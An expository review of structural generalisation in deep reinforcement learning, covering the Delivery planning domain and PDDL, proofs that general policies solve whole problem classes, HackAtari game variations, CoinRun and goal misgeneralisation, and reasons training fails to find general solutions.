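# Structural Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning: Architectural Inductive Bias and Formal Target Languages

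## Families of related problems and what structural generalisation means

Structural generalisation is the ability to solve new problems that share the rules of the training problems but differ from them in initial state, goal or number of objects. It remains a weak point of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error how to act. Deep reinforcement learning has produced programs that play chess, Go and Atari video games very well, but each result concerned one fixed game. Many researchers expect better generalisation to come from the design of the network, that is, its inductive bias. Geffner (2021), in *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, argues instead for first choosing a formal language in which to express what the network should learn.

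One of Geffner's examples is a toy problem called Delivery. An agent stands on a rectangular grid with packages scattered across it. It can step to a neighbouring cell, pick up a package from its current cell, or drop the package it is holding. It has to bring all the packages to a single target cell, carrying one at a time.

In a small problem of this kind, the grid has three rows and three columns, the agent starts in the top left corner, the only package is in the top right corner, and the target is the bottom right corner. Six actions solve it: right, right, pick up, down, down, drop. In a larger problem, the grid has nine rows and nine columns and there are four packages. The six-action list does not solve this problem, and no other fixed list would solve both. One rule does solve both: walk to the nearest undelivered package, pick it up, carry it to the target, drop it, and repeat until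 no package remains. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) draws the same distinction: the solution of a single planning problem is typically a fixed sequence of actions, whereas the solution of a family of problems is a policy that selects each action based on the current state and goal.

A person finds the Delivery rule in a few seconds, but it is an open question whether a learning program can find it, or something equivalent, from practice on small grids.

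### Learning to act by trial and error

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In Delivery, it includes where the agent is, where each package is and which package, if any, the agent holds. An *action* changes the state, and the environment then returns a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state or gives each available action a probability. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

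The aim is to find a policy with a high *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it as G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so reaching the same reward sooner gives a higher return. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state.

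For the small Delivery problem, a table could store all this. The agent can stand in 9 cells, and the package can be in 9 cells or in the agent's hand, which makes 90 states. The large problem has about 3.7 billion states. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, a function whose form (the *architecture*) stays fixed while training adjusts a large set of numbers (the *weights*). The usual training method, *gradient descent*, measures the error of the output, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, shifts every weight a little in that direction, and repeats these steps many times.

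Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, apply one standard version, the actor-critic method, to Delivery and nine other sets of problems. They use costs instead of rewards. Every action costs 1, so V(s) estimates the number of steps from state s to the goal. Suppose the network outputs V(s) = 9, the policy takes a step, and the network outputs 5 for the new state. Ignoring the discount, the new estimate for s is 1 + 5 = 6, so the old one was too high by 3. The update adjusts the value function's weights to move V(s) from 9 towards 6. It also adjusts the policy's weights to make this step more probable, because it turned out better than expected.

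The network uses the same weights for all states, so every update also changes its output for states the agent has never visited, including states of grids it has never been on. The update itself does not ensure that those outputs improve.

### The Delivery domain

Saying precisely that two problems "share their rules" requires a notation for rules. Classical planning, the study of how to find action sequences from an explicit description of the actions, has one. Today's standard is PDDL, from 1998, which descends from STRIPS, from 1971. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024) give a compact introduction to both in *AI Planning*.

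The notation starts from *predicates*, which name properties and relations. Delivery needs five: agent-at(c), package-at(p, c), adjacent(c, c′), holding(p) and hand-empty. Applying a predicate to particular objects gives an *atom*, such as package-at(p1, c13) for "package p1 is in row 1, column 3". A state is the set of all atoms that are true, and any atom missing from the set counts as false. An *action schema* is a rule with variables. It lists the *preconditions*, atoms that must be true before the action, and the *effects*, atoms that the action makes true or false. Three schemas describe everything that can happen in Delivery:

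| Schema | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(c, c′) | agent-at(c), adjacent(c, c′) | agent-at(c′) | agent-at(c) |
| pick(p, c) | agent-at(c), package-at(p, c), hand-empty | holding(p) | package-at(p, c), hand-empty |
| drop(p, c) | agent-at(c), holding(p) | package-at(p, c), hand-empty | holding(p) |

The schemas follow Bonet and Geffner's conference tutorial *Representation learning to act and plan* (2026), but with more readable names and with holding(p) made false after a drop. The tutorial's slide leaves it true, evidently by mistake, since a later slide lists holding among the atoms that drop affects.

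Predicates and schemas together make up the *domain*. The *instance* is the information particular to one problem: the objects, the atoms that are true at the start, and the atoms that have to be true at the end. A problem is usually written as a pair P = ⟨D, I⟩ of domain and instance information. For the small grid, I contains nine cells and one package. The initial atoms are agent-at(c11), package-at(p1, c13), hand-empty and 24 adjacent atoms that describe the grid's shape. The goal is the single atom package-at(p1, c33).

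Replacing the variables of a schema with objects gives a *ground action*, and computing its result takes only set operations. Chen and colleagues write the rule as s′ = (s \ del) ∪ add: take the old state, remove the atoms that the action makes false, and add those that it makes true. After two moves to the right, the small problem is in the state

{agent-at(c13), package-at(p1, c13), hand-empty, and the 24 adjacent atoms}.

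Now apply pick(p1, c13). Its three preconditions are agent-at(c13), package-at(p1, c13) and hand-empty; all three are in the set, so the agent can take the action. Removing package-at(p1, c13) and hand-empty, and then adding holding(p1), gives

{agent-at(c13), holding(p1), and the 24 adjacent atoms}.

The action drop(p1, c33) is not available in this new state, because agent-at(c33) is not in the set. The agent first has to move down twice.

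The three schemas do not depend on the size of the grid or the number of packages, but the ground actions do. If moves are counted only between neighbouring cells, the small problem has 42 ground actions and the large one has 936, most of which mention cells or packages that the small problem does not contain. A policy stored as a table from states to ground actions therefore cannot carry over from one instance to another, which is why Ståhlberg and colleagues have their network choose among possible next states instead. The predicates stay the same, so a function built on them is meaningful in every instance.

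### New states, new goals, new sizes

Let D be a domain and Q a class of its instances, such as all Delivery problems or only those with one package. A learner trains on finitely many instances from Q. It generalises structurally to the extent that the resulting policy solves other instances in Q without further training, where these may differ in initial state, goal and number of objects.

Usage varies. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, use the term "combinatorial generalisation" and reserve "structural" for puzzles of fixed size. They also distinguish three requirements that the general term groups together.

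The mildest form is generalisation to new states. The grid, the packages and the target stay the same, but the agent faces an arrangement it did not see in training. Every chess or Go program needs at least this, because training cannot cover every position.

Problems in a family can also differ in their goals. A policy that has only learned to bring everything to the bottom right fails if the target moves to another cell, so the goal has to be part of the input. In reinforcement learning, a policy that receives both the state and the goal is called *goal-conditioned*. In planning, the goal is often written into the state with a second copy of each predicate, so that one atom records where p1 *is* and another records that p1 *should* be at c33.

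New sizes are the hardest of the three. More cells and packages mean more atoms in every state, more actions to choose from and longer solutions. The benchmark that Aichmüller and colleagues use, from the 2023 International Planning Competition, is designed to increase all of these. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack towers of blocks, the largest training instance has 29 blocks and the largest test instance has 488, and the longest example solutions grow from 102 steps to 1,786. In Childsnack, another domain of the benchmark, the hardest test instance has 46,703,541 applicable actions in its first state. A conventional network with one input per cell and one output per action could not accept such an instance.

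Much of what the machine-learning literature calls generalisation is not structural generalisation. The most common test draws training and test examples from the same source. In Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels, the agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on levels drawn from everything the generator can produce. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the *generalisation gap* as the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels. The equivalent test in Delivery would train a policy on 200 random grids of at most five by five cells and test it on new grids within the same size limit. A policy could do well on this test and still fail on every six-by-six grid. Kirk and colleagues also point out a weakness in the gap itself. A policy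 that acts at random does equally badly on the training and test levels, so it gets a perfect score of zero.

Robustness to changed images is also a separate problem. The Distracting Control Suite, another benchmark in the survey, changes the colours of objects or the camera angle but keeps the task the same. Repainting the packages in Delivery would be a similar change. It changes no atom, so it cannot affect a policy that works from atoms, but it may break one that works from pixels. Passing such a test is no evidence that the policy can handle a fifth package.

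Finally, transfer learning permits further training in the new environment. Kirk and colleagues exclude it from their survey, whose title uses "zero-shot" to mean that the policy gets no training on the test instances and no data from them. An agent that needs another million steps on each new grid has not learned a policy for Delivery, though it may well have learned something useful on the old grids.

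### Solving one instance and solving all of them

In *Learning General Policies From Examples*, Bonet and Geffner (2025) treat a policy as a set of permitted steps from one state to the next, possibly several from the same state. The policy solves an instance if every path that starts at the initial state and follows permitted steps for as long as possible is finite and ends in a goal state. They show that this is equivalent to three conditions, which are easier to check one at a time.

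- The policy is *closed*: wherever it leads, as long as the goal is still ahead and within reach, it permits at least one step. A Delivery policy that has no answer when the agent stands on the target with a package in hand is not closed.
- It is *safe*: it never enters a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Delivery has no dead ends, since the agent can undo everything it does. The Spanner domain has them. There an agent walks down a one-way corridor collecting spanners that work only once, and if it leaves a needed one behind, the problem has become unsolvable.
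- It is *acyclic*: it permits no endless path. A policy under which the agent may pick up and drop the same package for ever fails here.

A policy solves a class Q, which is usually infinite, if it solves every instance in Q. Its solutions need not be the shortest. For example, suppose the target is at the left end of a single row of cells, the agent is five cells to its right, and the packages are four and seven cells to its right. Fetching the nearest package first takes 19 moves, while fetching the farther one first takes 17, but the nearest-package rule still solves the instance. Allowing longer solutions is essential in Blocksworld. Simple general policies exist there, but finding shortest solutions is computationally intractable, so no compact policy that decides quickly can be expected to produce them in every instance.

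An experiment can check only finitely many members of Q, so even a perfect score leaves open whether a policy solves the rest. Ståhlberg and colleagues tested their Delivery policies on 24 instances, with grids of up to nine by nine cells and up to four packages. The policies solved between 21 and 24 of them, depending on the training variant and how they were run. The network passes information between objects in 30 rounds and so, they note, cannot compute shortest paths of more than 30 steps. The test instances were too small to reveal this limit, because no two cells on a nine-by-nine grid are more than 16 steps apart. On a 17-by-17 grid, opposite corners are 32 steps apart, beyond the network's limit.

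Statistical testing helps only a little, because a policy that fails on one instance in ten will still pass thirty independent random tests about 4 per cent of the time. The results also apply only to the distribution from which the test instances are drawn, not to the whole class. If the generator stops at nine by nine, a thousand successes show only how the policy performs at that size or below.

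Generalisation can also be proved. In *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021) used a program to learn a Delivery policy, made up of a few readable rules, from two instances on grids of up to four by four. They tested the policy on at least 30 larger random instances, then proved that it solves every Delivery instance. They did this by showing that the policy always permits some step until it reaches the goal, and that some quantity decreases with every step and cannot decrease forever.

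The same method shows that the nearest-package rule always reaches the goal. The proof uses three numbers, in this order: the number of undelivered packages; 1 if the hand is empty and 0 if it is full; and the distance to the agent's current destination, either the nearest undelivered package or the target. A later number matters only when the earlier ones are equal. A move lowers the third number without changing the other two. Picking up a package lowers the second, which outweighs any increase in the third. Dropping a package on the target lowers the first. Since all three are whole numbers that cannot fall below zero, the process must stop, and since some step is always available while a package remains undelivered, it can stop only at the goal. The proof holds for any grid size and any number of packages because it depends on neither.

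The proof requires a policy that a person can read. A trained network is a long list of weights, and for most networks nobody has found the corresponding three numbers. Bonet and Geffner note in their 2025 paper that even a readable policy made of explicit rules, if it was learned from sample instances, is not guaranteed to work on other instances until someone analyses it and shows that it does.

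### Why classical planning, and what it leaves out

Delivery, Blocksworld and Spanner are all classical planning domains. Their states are discrete, the agent has complete information about them, and each action has exactly one outcome. Several of the papers above deliberately use this setting, although they study learning.

A shared domain makes the scope of the generalisation explicit. Kirk and colleagues define their problem for arbitrary collections of environments and remark that guarantees are almost certainly out of reach at this level of generality, because one can always construct a collection in which the training environments give no information about the others. Assuming a shared domain rules out such collections. The domain also supplies unlimited test instances of any size, and small instances allow exact checking. Ståhlberg and colleagues, for example, generated every reachable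 state of their training instances, together with the shortest paths to the goal.

Scores are also more informative in this setting. Bonet and Geffner ask in their tutorial what anyone can learn from a success rate of 80 per cent when 100 per cent is possible. A perfect policy exists for Delivery, so researchers can look for the cause of every failure. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in a warehouse, a quick and perfect general policy probably does not exist, and Aichmüller and colleagues use what their network has learned to guide a search. The tutorial also claims, "If RL doesn't work robustly here, it won't work robustly elsewhere". This is plausible, since the setting removes difficulties and adds few, but it is a conjecture. Even if it is true, a method that masters Delivery from atoms could still fail on camera images.

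Classical planning leaves out a lot. It assumes that someone has already chosen the objects and the predicates that describe them. A robot has a camera image instead, which may not show where it is. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a maze in which the same view of a door could come from many different places, each requiring a different action. Real sensors are also noisy, real actions sometimes fail, and a robot arm moves through continuous positions instead of from cell to cell. Chen and colleagues list extensions of the planning languages for uncertain outcomes, numbers, time and continuous processes, but most work on general policies stays with the classical core. Other researchers study how to learn a domain from images, or from noisy and partly hidden observations, and Bonet and Geffner's tutorial describes the results from images as mixed.

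Minigrid, the benchmark that Geffner simplified to get Delivery, shows how much the omissions matter. It is also a grid world with objects to fetch, but the agent sees only the part of the grid near it, its goals are given as English sentences (one tells it to fetch a grey box behind it, then visit a grey key and open a door), and it starts with neither predicates nor action schemas. In 2021 Geffner reported that learning programs needed millions of trials in Minigrid and still did not reach a success rate of 100 per cent. He found it more surprising that they behaved sensibly at all, given how little information they started with.

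## How deep reinforcement learning agents fail on related problems

Deep reinforcement learning agents have reached superhuman scores in every game of the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard set of Atari 2600 games for testing them. Researchers usually train and test an agent on the same version of a game, so these scores do not measure how well it plays when the game changes slightly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed the games after training. The agents often lost most of their score, even though most of the changes make the games easier for people.

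### Making Atari games easier

Earlier tests of this kind had mostly used harder versions of a game. A drop in score on a harder version is difficult to interpret, because people also score lower when a game gets harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked for changes that don't lower people's scores. If an agent fails after such a change, added difficulty is a less likely explanation.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that changes Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs, because the source code is proprietary and could not be rewritten. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a ten-lane road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing zero to each turns every car black. Finding the right cell can take some work. For example, Pong stores the position of the enemy's paddle in both cell 21 and cell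 50, but the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect.

By 2025 the tool offered more than 224 variations. The study used 32 variations across 17 games, with one to four per game. Some only change colours. Others stop the cars in Freeway, hold the ice floes still in Frostbite, remove the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player in Kangaroo, or give Ms. Pac-Man a different maze.

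Six of the agents play from screen images. Four (DQN, C51, M-DQN and i-DQN) estimate the value of each action, while PPO and IMPALA train a policy directly. Blüml and colleagues also tested several *object-centric* agents, whose input identifies the objects on the screen. Most agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, though some object-centric ones had trained for only 40 million. None had trained on the variations. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version.

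### Pong with the enemy paddle held still

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and runs from −21 to 21. The computer opponent moves its paddle up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below, so the paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball. An agent could learn to keep level with either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and in the normal game it would receive nearly the same reward either way.

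The variation distinguishes agents that follow the ball from agents that follow the enemy's paddle. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, HackAtari writes the enemy paddle's previous height back into memory, so the paddle stays where it last hit the ball. If the enemy hits the ball from near the top of the screen towards the bottom, an agent that follows the ball moves down and returns it, while one that follows the enemy's paddle stays near the top and misses.

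PPO's score fell from 18 in the original game to −15 in the variation. Blüml and colleagues measure such drops relative to a random player, which scores −20.6 in both versions. PPO's lead over the random player fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a loss of 85 per cent. IMPALA's score fell from 9 to 6, a loss of 10 per cent by the same measure.

To test whether holding the paddle still makes Pong harder in some way that people do not notice, Delfosse and colleagues trained new PPO agents on this variation from the start. These agents scored 18.1, slightly more than the 16.0 that agents trained on ordinary Pong scored in the ordinary game. With the paddle held still, the ordinary agents scored −12.6. The same training method can therefore master this variation, so the ordinary agents failed because of what they had learned.

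Importance maps, a common diagnostic, mark the parts of the image that influence an agent's choice. In Pong they mark the ball and both paddles, which looks reasonable, so they do not reveal the problem. Only changing the game shows how much the agent relies on the enemy's paddle. Even this test does not identify the exact rule inside the network, which may combine the positions of the paddle and the ball.

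### Scores of agents and people

To test whether the changes are easy for people, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online and analysed the results of 128 of them. Each person played one of 15 games, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, 15 minutes of the original and 15 minutes of one variation. The table gives scores before and after the change for five of the games.

| Player | Pong, enemy paddle still | Freeway, cars stopped | Boxing, player recoloured | Frostbite, floes still | Seaquest, no enemies |
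|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 → −15 | 27 → 0 | 92 → −2 | 5,431 → 198 | 5,916 → 268 |
| C51 | 5 → −13 | 32 → 0 | 77 → −7 | 5,165 → 22 | 123,623 → 0 |
| i-DQN | 19 → −18 | 33 → 0 | 96 → −2 | 6,198 → 0 | 6,336 → 1,134 |
| M-DQN | 20 → −16 | 34 → 0 | 95 → −2 | 8,349 → 28 | 18,170 → 1,392 |
| PPO | 18 → −15 | 31 → 8 | 99 → −1 | 301 → 9 | 1,836 → 0 |
| IMPALA | 9 → 6 | 33 → 35 | 94 → −3 | 281 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
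| People | −15 → −12 | 18 → 36 | −3 → −1 | 1,373 → 7,540 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

People's scores rose sharply in 11 of the 15 games and moderately in two. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the new maze lowered them from 997 points to 674.

In the human study, everyone played the variation last and no group played the original twice, so part of the gain may come from practice. The sample instruction page for Freeway also included the information that the cars would be stopped, which no agent was given. In Asterix, even a random player's score rose more than ninefold, so much of the gain there comes from a change in the scoring. Still, practice alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold gain in Frostbite, and the main argument requires only that people did not get worse.

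In these versions, the agents lose the advantage they had over people in the original games, but people do not play much better than the agents. In Pong with the still paddle, PPO scores −15, close to the −12 of people who had just learned the game, and in recoloured Boxing both score near zero.

### Agents that lost less

IMPALA stayed above human level on average across the variations. Scores were normalised as (A − R) / |H − R|, where A is the agent's score, R is the score from random play and H is a professional game tester's score on the original game. Random play therefore scores 0 and the tester scores 1, so an agent far above 1 can lose much of its score and still be above human level. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right cut IMPALA's score from 11,514 to 8,252, which is still about five times the human level. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in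 10 of the 15 games in the human study.

SCoBots, an object-centric agent that chooses its actions with a decision tree, lost the least performance, about 20 per cent overall. Recolouring the player in Boxing left its score at 51, and stopping the cars in Freeway raised its score there from 30 to 41. However, its original scores were low in several games (335 points in Space Invaders, against 1,406 for PPO), and a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man cut its score from 3,620 points to 90, less than a random player gets. Blüml and colleagues conclude that working with objects helps, especially against colour changes, but is not enough, because most gameplay changes still greatly reduce these agents' performance.

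They also conclude that changing the architecture affects an agent's ability to adapt more than changing the learning algorithm does. Their comparison does not really support this, because IMPALA differs from the other agents in both its algorithm and its network. They later attribute IMPALA's resilience to features of its algorithm, such as the way it corrects for data collected by an older policy. Their descriptions of PPO's network also conflict. In the main text, PPO has the same small network as DQN, but in the appendix it has an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, PPO and IMPALA had similar networks, and the difference between them in Pong would point to the algorithm as the cause.

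Which agent scores higher also depends on the variation. In one variation of Freeway with stopped cars, IMPALA scored 35 and PPO 8, but in another, IMPALA scored 11 and PPO 39.

The most recent HackAtari results are in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* by Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026). They gave the same transformer network a list of objects with positions measured either from a fixed corner of the screen or from the player. On the game variations, the agent lost 30 per cent of its performance with fixed coordinates but only 4 per cent with relative ones. A PPO agent that played from images lost only 7 per cent on these variations, far less than the 2025 results would suggest. Average drops therefore depend heavily on which games and changes a study includes and on how it measures the loss. The same image-based agent lost 88 per cent when the researchers merely shifted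 the whole picture, while the agent with relative coordinates lost about 1 per cent.

Derstroff and colleagues also varied the number of objects in Tag, a simple game where the agent must catch one target among moving distractors. An agent that used relative coordinates and trained with five distractors caught just as many targets with none or with ten. This is structural generalisation, but it relied on a perfect list of objects and on the researchers' choice of reference point. When they measured positions from a fixed landmark instead of the player, the number of catches fell from 22.4 to 1.4.

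### Harder task or failed generalisation

Comparing agents with people helps to show whether a changed version of a game is harder, but people bring a lifetime of experience to it. Retraining the agent on the changed version, as Delfosse and colleagues did for Pong, is a more direct check. Their 2024 study did the same for other games, with 10 million frames of training and only a few human players per game.

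| Game and change | PPO on the original | Same agents on the variation | PPO trained on the variation | People, original → variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, enemy paddle still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |

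In the first three games, agents that trained on the variation did about as well as ordinary agents do on the original. The drop in the third column is therefore a failure to generalise, even for Boxing, where people got worse.

Kangaroo is different because removing the monkeys makes the game safer but also removes the points for punching them. That mainly leaves the long climb to the young kangaroo at the top, which is the point of the game but which a random player does not complete. PPO cannot learn if it never reaches a reward, and it scored zero even when it trained on this version. Its zero after ordinary training is therefore weak evidence about generalisation, but it does show that the original agent had not learned to make the climb.

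Most of these changes also fall outside structural generalisation as defined here. Recolouring a boxer changes only the image, and freezing the enemy's paddle changes a rule of the game. The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man comes closest, since only the layout differs. In the 2025 study, PPO's score fell from 7,225 points to 357 in the new maze, not far above a random player's 202.

### Earlier benchmarks

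The problem was well known before HackAtari. The results in this part date from 2018 to 2023 and describe the agents of those years.

*BabyAI* (2018) introduced Minigrid and 19 levels of instruction-following tasks, and counted a level as solved at a success rate of 99 per cent. Agents learning by trial and error needed about 16,000 episodes to solve the easiest level tested, going to a red ball among grey boxes. They needed between 2.2 and 2.7 million episodes to learn to put one object next to another in a single room. Agents that imitated successful demonstrations needed fewer examples, but reached only 77 per cent on the hardest level after a million demonstrations. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 90.4 per cent with three small changes to the network.

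CoinRun tests whether agents can handle new levels. A character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

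Procgen extended the test to 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. Larger networks generalised better. In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order, much as in an ordinary Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

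Even training on thousands of levels does not help if they all share the same misleading regularity. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Under the paper's formal definition, the agent earns little reward, yet its behaviour is more probable under a mixture of policies that each pursue some goal than under a mixture of policies that pursue none.

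In another of their experiments, agents in a maze collected keys and earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

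More varied training reduced the problem. When just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

### What a success rate of 80 per cent means

In the CoinRun test, an agent can touch the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports results for an agent trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin in random places, this agent got it in 59 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and when it missed the coin it carried on to the right. A success rate therefore needs to be compared with what an agent would score if it had not learned the behaviour being tested.

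Agents with the same 80 per cent success rate can also be very different on tasks where 100 per cent is possible, such as the BabyAI levels, all of which a hand-written program can solve. One agent might solve every instance of four common kinds and none of a fifth, while another might make occasional mistakes on any kind. The first lacks part of the general solution, and more attempts at the same instance will not help it. The second may have roughly the right policy, but its errors add up on longer tasks.

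The BabyAI results show how quickly errors add up. Agents trained by imitation completed 97.9 per cent of missions on a level with single instructions. If errors were independent, they would complete 92 per cent of missions with four instructions in a row and 65 per cent of missions with twenty. On the corresponding level with sequences of up to four instructions, they completed 87.7 per cent, so longer missions must have caused some difficulty beyond the accumulation of independent errors. An average over all missions does not show this effect of length, so a test of structural generalisation should report success rates separately for each size and kind of instance.

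### The cause remains open

The retraining experiments show that an agent can score very well in a game and still fail when one detail changes, even though an agent trained by the same method on the changed version can master it. They do not show why training produced the failing policy. Most comparisons between agents, such as the one between IMPALA and PPO, change several things at once.

Two of the experiments changed a single factor. Langosco and colleagues changed where the coin appeared in training, and Derstroff and colleagues changed how the transformer's input described positions. Both changes helped a great deal, so an explanation has to include both the training data and the form of the input. But we cannot infer the cause of a failure from a remedy that works. Varied coin positions might compensate for an unsuitable network, and a better network might make them unnecessary. To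 separate these possibilities, researchers would have to vary the architecture, the algorithm and the training data independently on the same set of problems.

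## Why training does not pick out the general solution

When a trained network solves small instances of a domain but fails on larger ones, there are three possible explanations. The network may be unable to express the general solution, because no setting of its weights computes it. It may be able to express the general solution, but other functions score just as well in training. Or the general solution may score better than the function that training found, but the search never reached it. All three lead to a low success rate on the test instances, so that rate alone can't show which one occurred.

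Where a general policy is known, as for Delivery, trying to write it into the network's weights by hand would help show why training did not find it. If no weights work, the network cannot represent the policy. If some do, the policy's score on the training instances can be compared with the learned policy's. If the scores are equal, the training data do not distinguish the two policies. If the general policy scores higher, the search failed to find a better policy that the network can represent. If it scores lower, training rewards something other than generality, as can happen in Blocksworld.

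Hand-written weights are rarely available, so researchers rely on indirect signs of whether a network can express a solution. When it cannot, some training error often persists. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks, which keep a vector of numbers for each node and update it from the neighbours' vectors, to compute shortest distances from a starting node. A standard network cannot do this if nothing singles out the starting node, and its training loss stayed well above that of a network that could single it out. This sign is not fully reliable, because the Delivery network's 30-round limit does not show up on small grids.

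Ståhlberg and colleagues tested their network on Logistics, a domain in which trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. Trained with one of their two algorithms, the network solved only 8 of 22 test instances. The cause was partly logical, because the network cannot determine whether a vehicle carrying a package is in the package's destination city. Adding atoms that record whether a package is in the right city raised the share of instances solved to 91 per cent.

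In Spanner, the same algorithm solved 15 of 22 instances and failed when there were more spanners or nuts than in training, even though the network can express the test for dead ends that the domain requires. When the researchers replaced the network's value estimates during training with exact values from a table, the policy solved every instance. They conclude that training had sampled dead ends too rarely. The table also removed the network's estimation errors, so the experiment does not quite isolate the effect of sampling, but in either case the failures came from the training procedure and not from a limit on what the policy network could express.

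### Two functions with zero training loss

A small Blocksworld example shows how more than one solution can fit the training data. The goal is to put every block on the table, and a network has to estimate how many moves remain. Each move can put one block on the table, so the right answer is x, the number of blocks that rest on another block. The training set contains every arrangement of up to five blocks, so x is never more than 4.

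| Blocks in a single tower | x | f(x) = x | g(x) = min(x, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

Both functions have a training loss of exactly zero. They part at six blocks, where g is too low by one.

A wrong value does not immediately cause a wrong action. With a six-block tower, the only move is to take off the top block. After that, x is 4 and g ranks the next moves correctly. With a seven-block tower, the first move is also forced, but it leaves a tower of six and one loose block. The policy can then move the next block to the table (x = 4), move it onto the loose block (x = 5), or return the loose block to the tower (x = 6). The function f assigns these moves values of 4, 5 and 6, but g assigns 4 to all three, so a policy that follows g may keep taking the same block off and putting it back forever.

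Gradient descent does not favour f over g. The *ReLU*, a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Consider the network ReLU(x) + w · ReLU(x − 4), with one adjustable weight w. Setting w = 0 gives f and w = −1 gives g. On every training state ReLU(x − 4) is zero, so w has no effect on the loss and gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. A penalty on large weights would shrink w to zero, producing f. This penalty is an inductive bias, and it works because the right function happens to have the smaller weights.

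Blüml and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in Pong, between following the ball and following the enemy's paddle.

### When the agent does not know which instance it is in

A supervised learner that is unsure of an answer does best by giving the most likely one. In reinforcement learning, this can be a very bad choice. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name its category. If it guesses wrong, it loses 1 point and guesses again with the same picture, until a correct guess ends the episode.

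The picture determines the answer, so in training the best policy names the right category each time. DQN, a standard algorithm, learned this policy. When it misclassified a new picture, it repeated the same wrong guess at every step.

Suppose the training data leave three categories possible for a new picture, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an episode ends at the first correct guess or after 20 guesses. Always guessing the most likely category gives 0.4 × 20 = 8 wrong guesses on average. Trying the categories from most to least likely gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent that cannot remember its earlier guesses does best by guessing at random, choosing each category in proportion to the square root of its probability. That gives about 1.7 wrong guesses on average.

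In the general argument, the training data are evidence about which decision process the agent faces. Several processes fit this evidence, each with some probability. Testing is then treated as if one of them were drawn at the start of the episode and hidden from the agent. The agent sees the whole state but not the process, so the fully observed problem becomes partly observed. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, if the prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected test return equals its return in this partly observed problem. The best policy therefore generally needs memory, because the results of earlier actions help identify the hidden process. The best policy without memory may have to randomise its actions.

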